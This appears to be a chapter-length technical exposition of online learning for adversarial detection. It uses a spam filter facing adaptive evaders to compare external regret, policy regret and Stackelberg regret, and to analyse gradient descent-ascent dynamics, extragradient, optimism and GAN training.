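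Two other papers from 2026 obtain guarantees for a method much closer to ordinary retraining. The method, "follow the perturbed leader", retrains the detector on the whole history after adding noise. For each past sample, the detector draws a random number from a bell curve and uses it to favor one of the two verdicts. It then fits the model once, and draws new numbers for the next round. Without noise, one changed label can produce a very different model, and evaders can exploit this.

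*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has regret of order *d*√(*T*/σ) against adaptive smoothed evaders, up to logarithmic factors. The method doesn't need the base distribution, σ or *T* as inputs. The table compares this bound with the earlier ones for *d* = 10, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, omitting constants and factors logarithmic in *T*.

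| Where samples come from | Method | Regret grows as | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed population | Best possible | √(*dT*) | 0.003 |
| Smoothed evader, known base distribution | Hedge on a finite list | √(*dT* ln(1/σ)) | 0.007 |
| Smoothed evader, unknown base distribution | Lists built from past samples | √(*dT*/σ) | 0.03 |
| Smoothed evader, unknown base distribution | One noisy retraining per round | *d*√(*T*/σ) | 0.10 |

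Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, analyse nearly the same method when the samples come from one unknown population and an adaptive adversary chooses the losses. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*, had used retraining in this setting to achieve regret of order *T*^(3/4) against adaptive adversaries and √*T* only against oblivious ones. Buzaglo and Hazan achieve √*T* against adaptive adversaries, up to logarithmic factors. Their setting fits spam poorly because evaders change the messages themselves, so the smoothed model is closer to the problem.

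The logarithmic factors also matter in practice. Buzaglo and Hazan's bound for *N* models is a constant times √(*T* ln *N*)(ln *T*)². With 100 models, 10,000 rounds and a constant of 1, this is about 18,000, more than the detector could lose by being wrong every time. Hedge's bound for the same numbers is 152. Hedge therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for detectors with a short list of candidate models.

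*Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) covers detectors that report a probability of malice and incur a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit when the detector is confidently wrong. Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction keeps the loss finite. With a finite list of models, the regret bound is of order √(*T* ln *N*/σ), up to logarithmic factors, for both oblivious and adaptive evaders. For some richer classes, the bound is weaker against adaptive evaders. Liu and Roy assume that one model in the class gives the true probabilities, which is hard to justify when evaders keep changing what a given feature indicates.

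Noisy retraining has the same weakness as a weekly draw from a list, because spammers can probe any model that stays in use. The provider could instead train many noisy copies at once and pick one at random for each message, but each round would then require many retrainings.

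## Regret when evaders react to the detector

External regret tests other models on samples that evaders made to get past the deployed ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary responds to one sequence of choices while the player secretly makes another.

A learning rule can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives score badly. Suppose one model leads evaders to send items that every model misses. A detector that keeps deploying that model catches nothing, but its regret stays close to zero because no other model would have caught those items either.

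### A filter that makes spammers give up

In an invented example, a mail provider chooses between two filters each week. The loose filter misses 40% of spam and blocks no legitimate mail. The strict filter misses 30% of spam but blocks some legitimate mail, which the provider counts as a loss of 0.2 a week. Spammers need 35% of their messages to get through to cover their costs. They send spam if last week's filter was loose and send none if it was strict. In the first week, they send spam.

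| Provider's weekly loss | Spammers send | Spammers stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose filter** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Strict filter** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A provider that uses the loose filter all year loses 52 × 0.4 = 20.8. On the same mail, the strict filter would have lost 26, so the provider's external regret is zero. But if the provider had used the strict filter from the start, spammers would have given up after a week, and it would have lost only 0.5 + 51 × 0.2 = 10.7.

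Hedge would not converge to the better filter, because the loose filter has the lower loss in both columns. Any rule whose external regret per week goes to zero must end up using the loose filter almost all the time.

### Policy regret

Let *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the detector's loss in round *t* if it has deployed the models *x*₁ to *x*ₜ so far. Because the loss depends on the whole sequence, it can include the evaders' reaction to every possible history. If the detector deploys *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, its policy regret after *T* rounds is

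E[*f*₁(*X*₁) + … + *f*_T(*X*₁, …, *X*_T)] − min over *y* of [*f*₁(*y*) + *f*₂(*y*, *y*) + … + *f*_T(*y*, …, *y*)].

External regret uses *f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ₋₁, *y*) in the second part, which changes the current model but keeps the actual history. External regret and policy regret agree when evaders ignore the detector's past choices. In the spam example, the loose filter's policy regret is 20.8 − 10.7 = 10.1.

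No rule can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, the adversary picks a model *y* that the detector deploys in round 1 with probability *p* > 0. Every model has zero loss in round 1. In each later round, every model has a loss of 1 if the detector started with *y*, and 0 otherwise. The detector's expected loss over *T* rounds is *p*(*T* − 1), while starting with any other model and keeping it would have given zero loss. With two candidate models, the adversary can choose *y* so that *p* is at least 1/2, which makes policy regret at least (*T* − 1)/2. External regret is zero because all models have the same loss in each round.

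This adversary punishes a single choice forever. A more plausible one also defeats EXP3, a version of Hedge that learns only from the losses of the models it deploys. This second adversary simulates EXP3 and sets each model's loss equal to the simulation's current probability of drawing that model. EXP3 drifts towards equal probabilities and loses a constant amount per round. If a detector stuck to one model instead, its average loss would fall towards zero.

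### Holding each model for a block of rounds

Low policy regret becomes possible if evaders react only to the current model and the *m* before it. In the spam example, *m* is 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any rule with low external regret against adaptive adversaries and run it more slowly:

1. Divide the *T* rounds into blocks of τ rounds each, with τ larger than *m*.
2. At the start of each block, let the rule draw a model, and deploy that model for the whole block.
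3. At the end of the block, give the rule a single number, the average loss over the block, and let it update once.

With ten-week blocks in the spam example, a strict block that follows a loose one has an average loss of (0.5 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.23. A loose block that follows a strict one has an average loss of (0 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 0.36. The comparison now correctly favors the strict filter.

However, the provider must judge each filter only by the blocks in which it was deployed. If the provider replayed the mail from that strict block through the loose filter, it would get an average loss of 0.04 and draw the wrong conclusion again. Stored samples let Hedge score every model for external regret, but they don't show how evaders would have reacted to a model the provider didn't deploy. Observing only the deployed model's loss is called bandit feedback. EXP3 needs only this feedback, and its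 external regret still grows as √*T*.

To find the best block length, suppose that the original rule has regret of at most *C*√*J* over *J* rounds. The policy regret has three sources:

- **The rule's own regret.** The rule goes through only *T*/τ updates, each covering τ rounds, so this part is at most τ × *C*√(*T*/τ) = *C*√(*T*τ).
- **Reactions to the previous model.** These can distort the first *m* rounds of each block, by at most 1 per round, which adds up to *Tm*/τ. After that, evaders behave as if the current model had always been in place.
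- **Leftover rounds.** An incomplete block at the end adds at most τ.

Longer blocks increase the first part and reduce the second. For a fixed *m*, the two parts grow at the same rate when √(*T*τ) = *T*/τ, which gives τ = *T*^(1/3) and policy regret of order *T*^(2/3). By the same calculation, a rule with external regret of order *T*^*q* has policy regret of order *T*^(1/(2−*q*)).

For EXP3 with two models and a million rounds, Arora, Dekel and Tewari's formula gives blocks of about 47 rounds. The regret bound is then about 43,000 (0.043 per round) if *m* = 1, and about 235,000 if *m* = 10. A defender who knew that *m* was 10 could use blocks of 218 rounds and reduce the bound to about 92,000.

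### When T^(2/3) is the best possible rate

A penalty for changing models is a simple case of a loss with memory, because it depends on the current model and the previous one. Suppose that evaders ignore the detector, but each change of model carries a penalty of 1. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) proved in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that regret under bandit feedback must then grow as *T*^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if losses may drift outside a fixed range. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that the same bound holds for losses between 0 and 1.

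The argument uses two models whose losses rise and fall together at random, with one always better by about *T*^(−1/3). A detector that stays with one model sees only the shared movement. It can compare the two only by switching, and because the gap is so small, it needs about *T*^(2/3) switches to tell which is better. Making those switches incurs *T*^(2/3) in switching costs, but without them the detector may lose *T*^(−1/3) in each of *T* rounds, which also totals *T*^(2/3).

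An ordinary random walk would soon leave the range from 0 to 1, so Dekel and colleagues build each round's loss by adding noise to the loss of an earlier round. They find the earlier round by writing the current round's number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. In a million rounds, no loss accumulates more than 20 noise terms, and each switch still reveals very little.

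*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since settled the logarithmic factor. For a fixed number of models, the best possible regret grows as (*T*/log *T*)^(2/3), so holding one model throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's method switches up to four times per block, at random moments, and gives more weight to losses observed just before and after a switch. At a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about six, although unknown constants could offset it. The result assumes evaders who don't react, so it doesn't show that blocks are suboptimal against those who do.

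A detector that sees every model's loss can do better against switching costs, because comparing models in the same round cancels out their shared movement. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that this advantage disappears against adversaries who remember two past choices, again with drifting losses. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) proved the same for adversaries who remember one past choice, with losses in a fixed range. In their construction, each round's loss depends on the quality of the previous round's model and includes a penalty for switching. A detector that sees every current loss therefore learns the quality of only one model.

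The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret for a fixed number of models, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Evaders | Detector sees every model's current loss | Detector sees only the deployed model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Don't react | √*T* | √*T* |
| Don't react, but each change of model costs 1 | √*T* | *T*^(2/3) |
| React to a fixed number of past models | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(2/3) |
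| React to the whole history | *T* | *T* |

These lower bounds describe how fast regret grows, but their values can be tiny. Feng and Loh's bound, *T*^(2/3)/(500 log₂ *T*), is only about 1 after a million rounds.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A provider that keeps the strict filter all year has no policy regret, but its external regret is 10.7 − 0.4 = 10.3, because the loose filter would have lost nothing once the spammers had left. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some settings, every sequence of choices with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

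Their example, stated in terms of gains, has two actions, 0 and 1. After two 1s, the player earns 1/2 for playing 1 and 1 for playing 0. Otherwise the player earns nothing. Always playing 1 earns 1/2 per round, which is the best long-run average. But in every round the player could have earned 1 by playing 0, so external regret grows by 1/2 per round. Repeating 1, 1, 0 leaves no external regret but earns only 1/3 per round. The paper's main text sketches a version that treats the two actions alike. In that version, repeating 0, 0, 1, 1 earns 1/2 per round without external regret, so the conflict disappears. The proof in the appendix uses the version described first.

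Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that low external regret and low policy regret are less likely to conflict when the opponent is self-interested than when it wants to inflict regret. They show that if both sides use a stable rule with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. A rule is stable if changing the last *m* observations barely changes its next choice. Hedge is one such rule, and when both sides use it, their policy regret over *T* rounds is of order *m*√*T*.

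This guarantee is less reassuring for a detector than it sounds, because in the comparison the detector switches to another model for only the last *m* rounds. An evader who learns slowly hardly reacts in that time, so the hypothetical outcome is close to the one used in external regret. If evaders would take 1,000 rounds to give up on a stricter filter, the comparison doesn't reflect this unless *m* is about 1,000. Once *m* reaches √*T*, the bound is of the same order as the total number of rounds.

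They also define a matching kind of equilibrium, called a policy equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by switching to a fixed choice once the other side had reacted to the switch. Formally, it is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules, each of which maps the opponent's recent choices to a reply. When both sides have low policy regret, their play approaches the set of these equilibria. When both sides have low external regret, average play instead approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which neither side would gain by switching to a fixed choice while the other side carried on as before.

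Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but the reverse is false. In the spam example, a permanent strict filter with no spam is a policy equilibrium, because loosening the filter would bring the spammers back. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the provider would gain by loosening the filter if the spammers stayed away regardless.

### Evaders who respond to the current model

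Research on online strategic classification considers senders who see the current model before they alter their message and who don't care about earlier models. Stackelberg regret compares the detector's loss with that of the best fixed model, assuming that each sender would have responded to that model instead:

Σ ℓ(*h*ₜ, *r*ₜ(*h*ₜ)) − min over *h* of Σ ℓ(*h*, *r*ₜ(*h*)),

where *r*ₜ(*h*) is what sender *t* would submit when facing model *h*, and ℓ is the resulting loss. This is policy regret against evaders with no memory of past models. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) introduced the term for this setting.

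Low external regret can conflict with low Stackelberg regret. In the two-tactic game, retraining on the whole history had the lowest external regret of any deterministic rule, yet it caught less than a model fixed on A. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, found a similar conflict between two linear filters. When senders adapt to filter 1, it is wrong on 20% of messages, while filter 2 would be wrong on only 5% of the same messages. When senders adapt to filter 2, it is wrong on 25% of messages, while filter 1 would be wrong on 90%. Low external regret therefore requires using filter 2 almost always, although filter 1 makes fewer mistakes when senders adapt to whichever filter is in use.

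The amount of regret a defender can avoid depends on what it can infer about how evaders would have responded to classifiers it didn't deploy. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) assumes that the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and learns the type of each attack, so it can work out those responses. Chen and colleagues assume only that senders move their messages by at most a known distance δ. The original message is then within δ of the one received, and anything else the sender could have submitted is within 2δ. If another filter's boundary is more than 2δ from the received message, that filter would have given the same verdict on every version the sender could have submitted, so the defender knows what its loss would have been.

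Their algorithm, Grinder, uses this to divide the space of filters into regions. Its Stackelberg regret is of order √*T* times a factor that grows slowly as the smallest region shrinks, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds even if senders don't choose their best response, as long as they stay within δ. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) gives a bound of √*d* × *T*^(3/4) for the 2017 setting, where *d* is the number of features, and extends it to evaders who plan ahead.

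### Revealing or hiding the model

Providers often keep their filters secret, hoping to make evasion harder. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show that this can backfire. They assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, as in the "realizable" case of *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023). Each message can take up to *k*_out forms, and each form can come from up to *k*_in originals.

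If the provider reveals its model, the best deterministic method makes on the order of *k*_out × *L* mistakes, where *L* is the Littlestone dimension from the previous section. If it hides the model, senders respond to a weighted average of past models, in which each model counts γ times as much as the one after it. Shao and colleagues give a method whose mistake bound is larger by a factor of *k*_in/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that *k*_in and 1/(1 − γ) are each unavoidable in some cases.

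With γ = 0.9 and *k*_in = 8, the factor is 80. Hiding the model causes two problems:

- **Less informative blocked messages.** A sender who can see that no version will pass leaves the message alone, so the filter learns what the original looked like. A sender who has to guess may alter the message anyway, and the filter can't tell which of the *k*_in originals it came from.
- **Slow reactions.** After a change of model, the old ones still influence senders for a while. With γ = 0.9, their weight takes 22 rounds to fall below 10%.

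These results are worst-case bounds for deterministic detectors and assume that senders know all the past models exactly, so they don't justify publishing filters in general. In the two-tactic game, for example, hiding each draw doubled a randomising detector's catch rate. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies detectors that randomise but show each sender the model drawn. The sender therefore has no uncertainty about the model, but randomising can still make it harder for an adversary to choose which sender arrives, because the adversary sees only the probabilities before choosing.

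### Evaders with archives

The blocking method needs the effects of old models to wear off within a block. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call this bounded-memory assumption "somewhat stringent", and evaders who keep an archive of old tactics would seem to violate it, though some archives do no harm. Suppose evaders in the two-tactic game save tactic A while the detector concentrates on it, then reuse it as soon as the detector moves to B. Having A saved lets them react faster, so their behaviour settles earlier in each block, and they use the same tactic they would have used against a detector that had always concentrated on B.

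Trying different models from an archive does lasting damage if evaders learn something from one model that works against the others. Suppose evaders respond to a period on B by inventing tactic C, which both models catch only 10% of the time. They would never have invented C if the detector had stayed on A. Staying on A would have caught 30% indefinitely, but returning to A now catches 10%. Policy regret grows by 0.2 in every later round, as in the impossibility proof, and no block length can prevent it. External regret doesn't measure this loss, because both models catch C equally often.

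Even if evaders eventually forget, a long memory can make the guarantee useless. If *m* is known and the block length is set accordingly, the bound grows as *m*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). Arora, Dinitz and colleagues state that no method achieves low policy regret once *m* grows with *T*. This seems too strong, since the blocking bound per round still vanishes if *m* is known and grows more slowly than *T*. But it vanishes very slowly. With two models, a memory of 30 days and daily rounds over ten years, the EXP3 bound is about 0.86 per day, out of a maximum possible loss of 1.

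Under Shao and colleagues' weighted average, senders' memory of past models fades gradually, over roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. As γ approaches 1, senders respond to the average of all past models, as in fictitious play, and the mistake bound grows without limit.

Whether the detector can recover from its experiments may matter more than the length of the evaders' memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari cite earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter showing that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. An operator could look for such recovery by reinstating an old model for a whole block and checking whether its catch rate returns to its earlier level. If the rate stays lower, the evaders may have learned something permanent, although other changes in the mail could have the same effect.

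## Retraining in small steps: gradient dynamics between detector and generator

The small corrective steps described in the first section are gradient steps. Each moves the model in the direction that raises the detector's payoff fastest, by an amount proportional to a step size *s*. Evaders who change their messages gradually do the same with their own payoff. In a zero-sum game, one side ascends the function that the other descends, so the process is called gradient descent-ascent.

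### Circles and spirals in the two-tactic game

Let *x* = *p* − 0.4 and *y* = *q* − 0.3 be the distances from equilibrium of the detector's and the evaders' probabilities of choosing A. Multiplying out the four catch rates gives

catch rate = 0.48 + *xy*.

Apart from the constant, the running example is therefore the game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, a standard test case for gradient methods. The catch rate rises by *y* per unit of *x*, so the detector adds *sy* to *x*. It rises by *x* per unit of *y*, so the evaders, who want it low, subtract *sx* from *y*. If both sides move at the same time, the new squared distance from equilibrium is

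(*x* + *sy*)² + (*y* − *sx*)² = (1 + *s*²)(*x*² + *y*²).

With *s* = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds the distance is 1.64 times as large. Play circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, a little further out each time. If it starts at *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the evaders' share of A reaches zero after about 260 rounds, or five years of weekly retraining.

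The spiral comes from taking discrete steps. If both sides adjust continuously, *x* changes at rate *y* and *y* at rate −*x*, so *x*² + *y*² changes at rate 2*xy* − 2*xy* = 0 and the path is a circle. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains that a step of any positive length follows the tangent to that circle and so ends outside it.

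They then let the two sides take turns, so the evaders respond to the newly retrained detector. The new *x* is still *x* + *sy*, but the new *y* is *y* minus *s* times the new *x*. This change keeps *x*² + *y*² + *sxy* exactly constant, so play stays on an ellipse. With *s* = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium varies by about 5% over a circuit and has no long-run trend. Bailey and colleagues prove that play is also recurrent in larger games of this type if the steps are short enough (in this example, *s* must be below 2). Turn-taking also fits real detection better, so a steady cycle is a more natural prediction than an outward spiral.

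### Recurrence and the drift to extremes

The circle is one case of the recurrence theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, which covers continuous-time versions of both Hedge and gradient steps. It requires an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every option some probability, but the two sides may use different learning rules.

The proof relies on a quantity that never changes along a path. If both sides use Hedge in the running example, it is

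*H* = −0.4 ln *p* − 0.6 ln(1 − *p*) − 0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*).

*H* has its minimum of about 1.28 at equilibrium and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. A path that starts away from equilibrium keeps its higher value of *H*, so it never reaches equilibrium, and no option's probability approaches zero. For a general regulariser *h*, the conserved quantity is the sum over both players of *h*\*(*u*) − *u*·*x*\*. Here *u* is the player's running total of payoffs for each option, *x*\* is the player's equilibrium strategy, and *h*\*(*u*) is the highest value of *u*·*x* − *h*(*x*) over all strategies *x*.

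The argument also uses the fact that, if we describe each player by the differences between its running totals, a small region of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves. The conserved quantity confines the region to a bounded space, which can't hold infinitely many non-overlapping regions of equal volume, so the region must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every starting point is recurrent.

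If the game has no interior equilibrium, the options that appear in no equilibrium die out and play keeps moving among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

*H* is no longer conserved when the two sides update in separate rounds. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that Hedge moves away from an interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some probability is zero. This holds even if the two sides use different or shrinking step sizes, and other regularised rules also tend to leave the equilibrium. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently shows how this happens for Hedge with constant steps. A version of *H* rises in each round by at least a quarter of a term that measures how much the options'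 payoffs differ. Because this version never falls and has no upper bound, every round after some point must have at least one tiny probability.

Cheung proves that with small enough steps and a unique interior equilibrium, at least two action probabilities repeatedly fall below any positive threshold and later recover above a fixed level. A detector could therefore almost stop using one of its models for a very long time, then return to it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that players who update on sampled actions drift in a similar way, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that Hedge leaves the neighbourhood of equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games.

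However, the drift can be too slow to notice. If both sides of the running example use Hedge with a step size of 0.1, a cycle near equilibrium takes about 280 rounds, and the distance from equilibrium takes about 2,750 rounds to double. To an operator who retrained weekly, this would look like a regular cycle, with each repetition lasting more than five years.

### How regret can vanish while play circles

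Over a full trip around the circle, *y* averages zero, so any fixed model would have caught 48% on average. The product *xy* also averages zero, so the moving detector catches 48% too and has no regret. An unfinished trip adds at most a constant amount of regret, so regret per round shrinks as 1/*T*.

Low regret is weak evidence that the current model is hard to exploit. On a circle of radius 0.3, the catch rate stays between 43.5% and 52.5%, while *p* varies between 0.1 and 0.7. At *p* = 0.1, the detector's exploitability is 0.21, and a new evader who went straight to tactic A would cut the catch rate to 27%.

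Bailey and colleagues show that when the two sides take turns, a detector using gradient steps has bounded regret whatever the evaders do. Its total regret relative to a fixed model at distance *D* from the starting model is at most *D*²/*s*. For example, a detector that starts at *p* = 0.5 with *s* = 0.1 has a regret of at most 2.5 relative to always concentrating on A, however many rounds pass. But this regret counts each tactic twice, once against the model the evaders were responding to and once against the retrained model. If evaders respond within hours of each deployment, the retrained model hardly ever faces the old tactic, although that pairing makes up half of the total.

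The bound also allows *x* to take any value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) analyses players who return to the permitted range whenever a step takes them outside it. Its method halves the step size if an accumulated error term grows too large, and the average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/*T*.

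Regret can vanish even on an outward spiral. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study simultaneous gradient steps of fixed size in two-by-two games. Each player keeps a running total of payoffs and converts it into a probability, stopping at 0 or 1 if the total goes further. Their argument has three steps:

1. Each circuit increases the distance of the running totals from equilibrium by about a constant amount, and the time a circuit takes is proportional to that distance. After *k* circuits, about *k*² rounds have passed.
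2. The players' probabilities change in only a fixed number of rounds per circuit. For the rest of the time, the players repeat the same choices.
3. Regret accumulates only when the probabilities change, so each circuit adds at most a constant. Over *T* rounds, the total is of order √*T*.

Eventually, at least one side plays a pure strategy in every round. The deployed model stays the same for longer and longer stretches, much as in fictitious play, while the average of all models converges to equilibrium.

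### Turning the spiral inwards

Since a plain step leaves the circle on the outside, a convergent method has to bend the step inwards. Extragradient, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, does so by looking ahead. Both sides take a trial step, measure the gradients at the trial point, return to where they were and take the real step using those measurements:

- The trial point is (*x* + *sy*, *y* − *sx*).
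- The detector's real step adds *s* times the trial value of *y*, so the new *x* is *x* + *s*(*y* − *sx*) = (1 − *s*²)*x* + *sy*.
- The evaders' real step subtracts *s* times the trial value of *x*, so the new *y* is *y* − *s*(*x* + *sy*) = (1 − *s*²)*y* − *sx*.

The squared distance is therefore multiplied by (1 − *s*²)² + *s*² = 1 − *s*² + *s*⁴, which is below 1 whenever *s* is below 1. With *s* = 0.1, the distance falls to 61% of its starting value in 100 rounds. With a longer step of *s* = 0.5, it falls to about 0.003% over the same number of rounds.

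Optimism achieves nearly the same effect without a trial step. The detector adds 2*sy*ₜ − *sy*ₜ₋₁ instead of *sy*ₜ, so it moves as if the latest change in the evaders' behaviour would repeat. The evaders do the same. This forecast closely approximates the gradient that extragradient would have measured at the trial point. The forecast relies on recent feedback, so late labels can make it inaccurate.

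Regularisation instead penalises each side by (μ/2) times its squared distance from a reference point. The penalty makes each side's objective curve like a parabola (strongly convex for the side that minimises, strongly concave for the side that maximises), so the updates pull both sides towards the reference point as well as rotating them. If the reference point is the equilibrium, each round multiplies the squared distance from it by (1 − *s*μ)² + *s*². With μ = *s* = 0.1 this is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient.

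In practice, nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so the penalty moves where play settles. If a penalty with μ = 0.1 pulls both sides towards 50%, the detector settles at *p* = 0.421, where its exploitability is 0.006. With a weaker penalty, it would settle closer to 0.4 but take longer. This trade-off disappears if the curvature is a real part of the payoffs, because play then settles at the true equilibrium.

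### Which methods need the evaders' cooperation

The usual proofs of last-iterate convergence assume that both sides follow the method. This assumption is demanding for extragradient, because the provider would have to deploy a trial model, spammers would have to respond to it, and both would have to return to their earlier behaviour before making the real change. Bailey and colleagues likewise dismiss several other ways of imitating continuous time because they would require opponents to coordinate their updates, which is unnatural in a zero-sum game.

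We can calculate what a detector achieves alone in the running example. In the table, the step size is always 0.1, and evaders take plain gradient steps unless noted otherwise. The detector's penalty has μ = 0.1 and pulls the detector towards *p* = 0.5.

| Updates | Squared distance, per round | Distance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, simultaneous | × 1.0100 | × 1.64 |
| Plain steps, in turn | No trend | Within about 5% |
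| Extragradient on both sides, simultaneous | × 0.9901 | × 0.61 |
| Optimism on both sides, simultaneous | × 0.9899 | × 0.60 |
| Optimism for the detector only, simultaneous | × 1.0001 | × 1.01 |
| Optimism for the detector only, in turn | × 0.9900 | × 0.61 |
| Penalty for the detector only, in turn | × 0.9900 | × 0.61 |

If both sides update at the same time, optimism on just one side cancels the outward drift but leaves a cycle. If they take turns, there is no drift to cancel, and an optimistic detector is enough to make play converge. The detector's own penalty also makes play converge. It doesn't move the detector's settling point, because the evaders stop adjusting only when both tactics get through equally often, which happens at *p* = 0.4. It does shift the evaders' share of A, from 30% to 29%.

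These results depend on evaders taking small steps down the gradient. They don't cover evaders who jump to a best response or who update much faster than the detector. A designer who simulates both sides can avoid this limitation by choosing an update rule for the evader that makes training converge.

### How fast the deployed models can converge

Extragradient and optimistic gradient steps converge exponentially in a fixed game such as the running example, but the speed depends on the game and can be very slow. Theorists therefore also look for rates that hold for every game of a given size. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these rates for the duality gap of the strategies actually played. When each side learns the exact payoff of all its options after every round, the gap shrinks as 1/√*T* under both methods, and neither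 can guarantee a faster rate across all games of that size. Anchoring, which adds a gradually fading pull towards the starting point, improves the rate to 1/*T*.

A fixed penalty gives a rate of about (log *T*)/*T*, but the designer must know the number of rounds in advance to set its strength, and the guarantee covers only the final round. With a penalty that fades over time, the guarantee covers every round, but at the slower rate of *T*^(−1/4). Optimistic Hedge has no uniform rate because of the slowly shrinking loops described earlier, but its averages converge at 1/*T*.

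Cai, Luo and colleagues use the fast convergence of those averages to make the deployed strategies converge fast too. Each side runs optimistic Hedge in the background but plays the average of all the strategies Hedge has produced so far. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, each side can use its payoffs against the opponent's successive averages to calculate what Hedge would have earned against the opponent's latest background strategy. It then passes that figure to Hedge. The gap in round *T* is then of order (log *d*)/*T*, where *d* is the number of options. Earlier methods with a rate of 1/*T* had bounds that grew as a power of *d*. For a detector, this means deploying a mixture of past models, as in fictitious play, except that the mixture also determines what the detector learns. The evaders still have to use the same method.

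Convergence is much slower if each side sees only the payoff of the option it used. In 2023 the best known rates were *T*^(−1/8) with high probability and *T*^(−1/6) on average. Cai, Luo and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to *T*^(−1/5). Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) then showed in *The Harder Path* that if neither side can observe the other's moves, the root-mean-square gap can't shrink faster than *T*^(−1/4), and the average gap can't shrink faster than *T*^(−1/3). They give algorithms that achieve these rates up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches *T*^(−1/4) for games in which each side chooses from a convex set rather than a list of options.

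The two-tactic game shows why the limit exists. When evaders use A exactly 30% of the time, both models catch 48%, so the results don't indicate which model the detector should use more. The detector learns less in each round as the evaders get closer to equilibrium.

Fiegel and colleagues make this precise with two games whose payoffs differ by about ε. A player can tell them apart only when its opponent is away from equilibrium. If the opponent is at distance δ from equilibrium, each round provides information of order (δε)², and the player needs a constant total over *T* rounds. Last-iterate convergence forces δ to shrink along with ε, so *T*ε⁴ must be about 1, which gives ε = *T*^(−1/4). If the opponent could stay far from equilibrium, *T*ε² would only need to be about 1, giving the *T*^(−1/2) rate that averages achieve. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for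 averages and 100 million for the last iterate, which is the deployed model.

A detector may be able to avoid this limit, since labelled samples often show which tactic the evaders used. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who see each other's moves can estimate the whole payoff table and return to a rate of *T*^(−1/2). Evaders who learn only whether a message passed face a harder problem. One of the algorithms that reach the limit would not work against real spammers, because it requires both players to use a shared random number to decide in which rounds to experiment.

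### Detectors trained against generators

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known application of gradient descent-ascent. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here, the discriminator is the detector and the generator is the evader. The same designer runs both and can choose any update rule for each.

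Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?*, reduce this to an example with one parameter on each side, the Dirac-GAN. All real data lie at the point 0, the generator places all its samples at θ, and the detector gives a sample at *z* the score ψ*z*, where a high score indicates a fake. For a standard GAN loss, the detector maximises and the generator minimises

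−ln(1 + e^(−θψ)) − ln 2.

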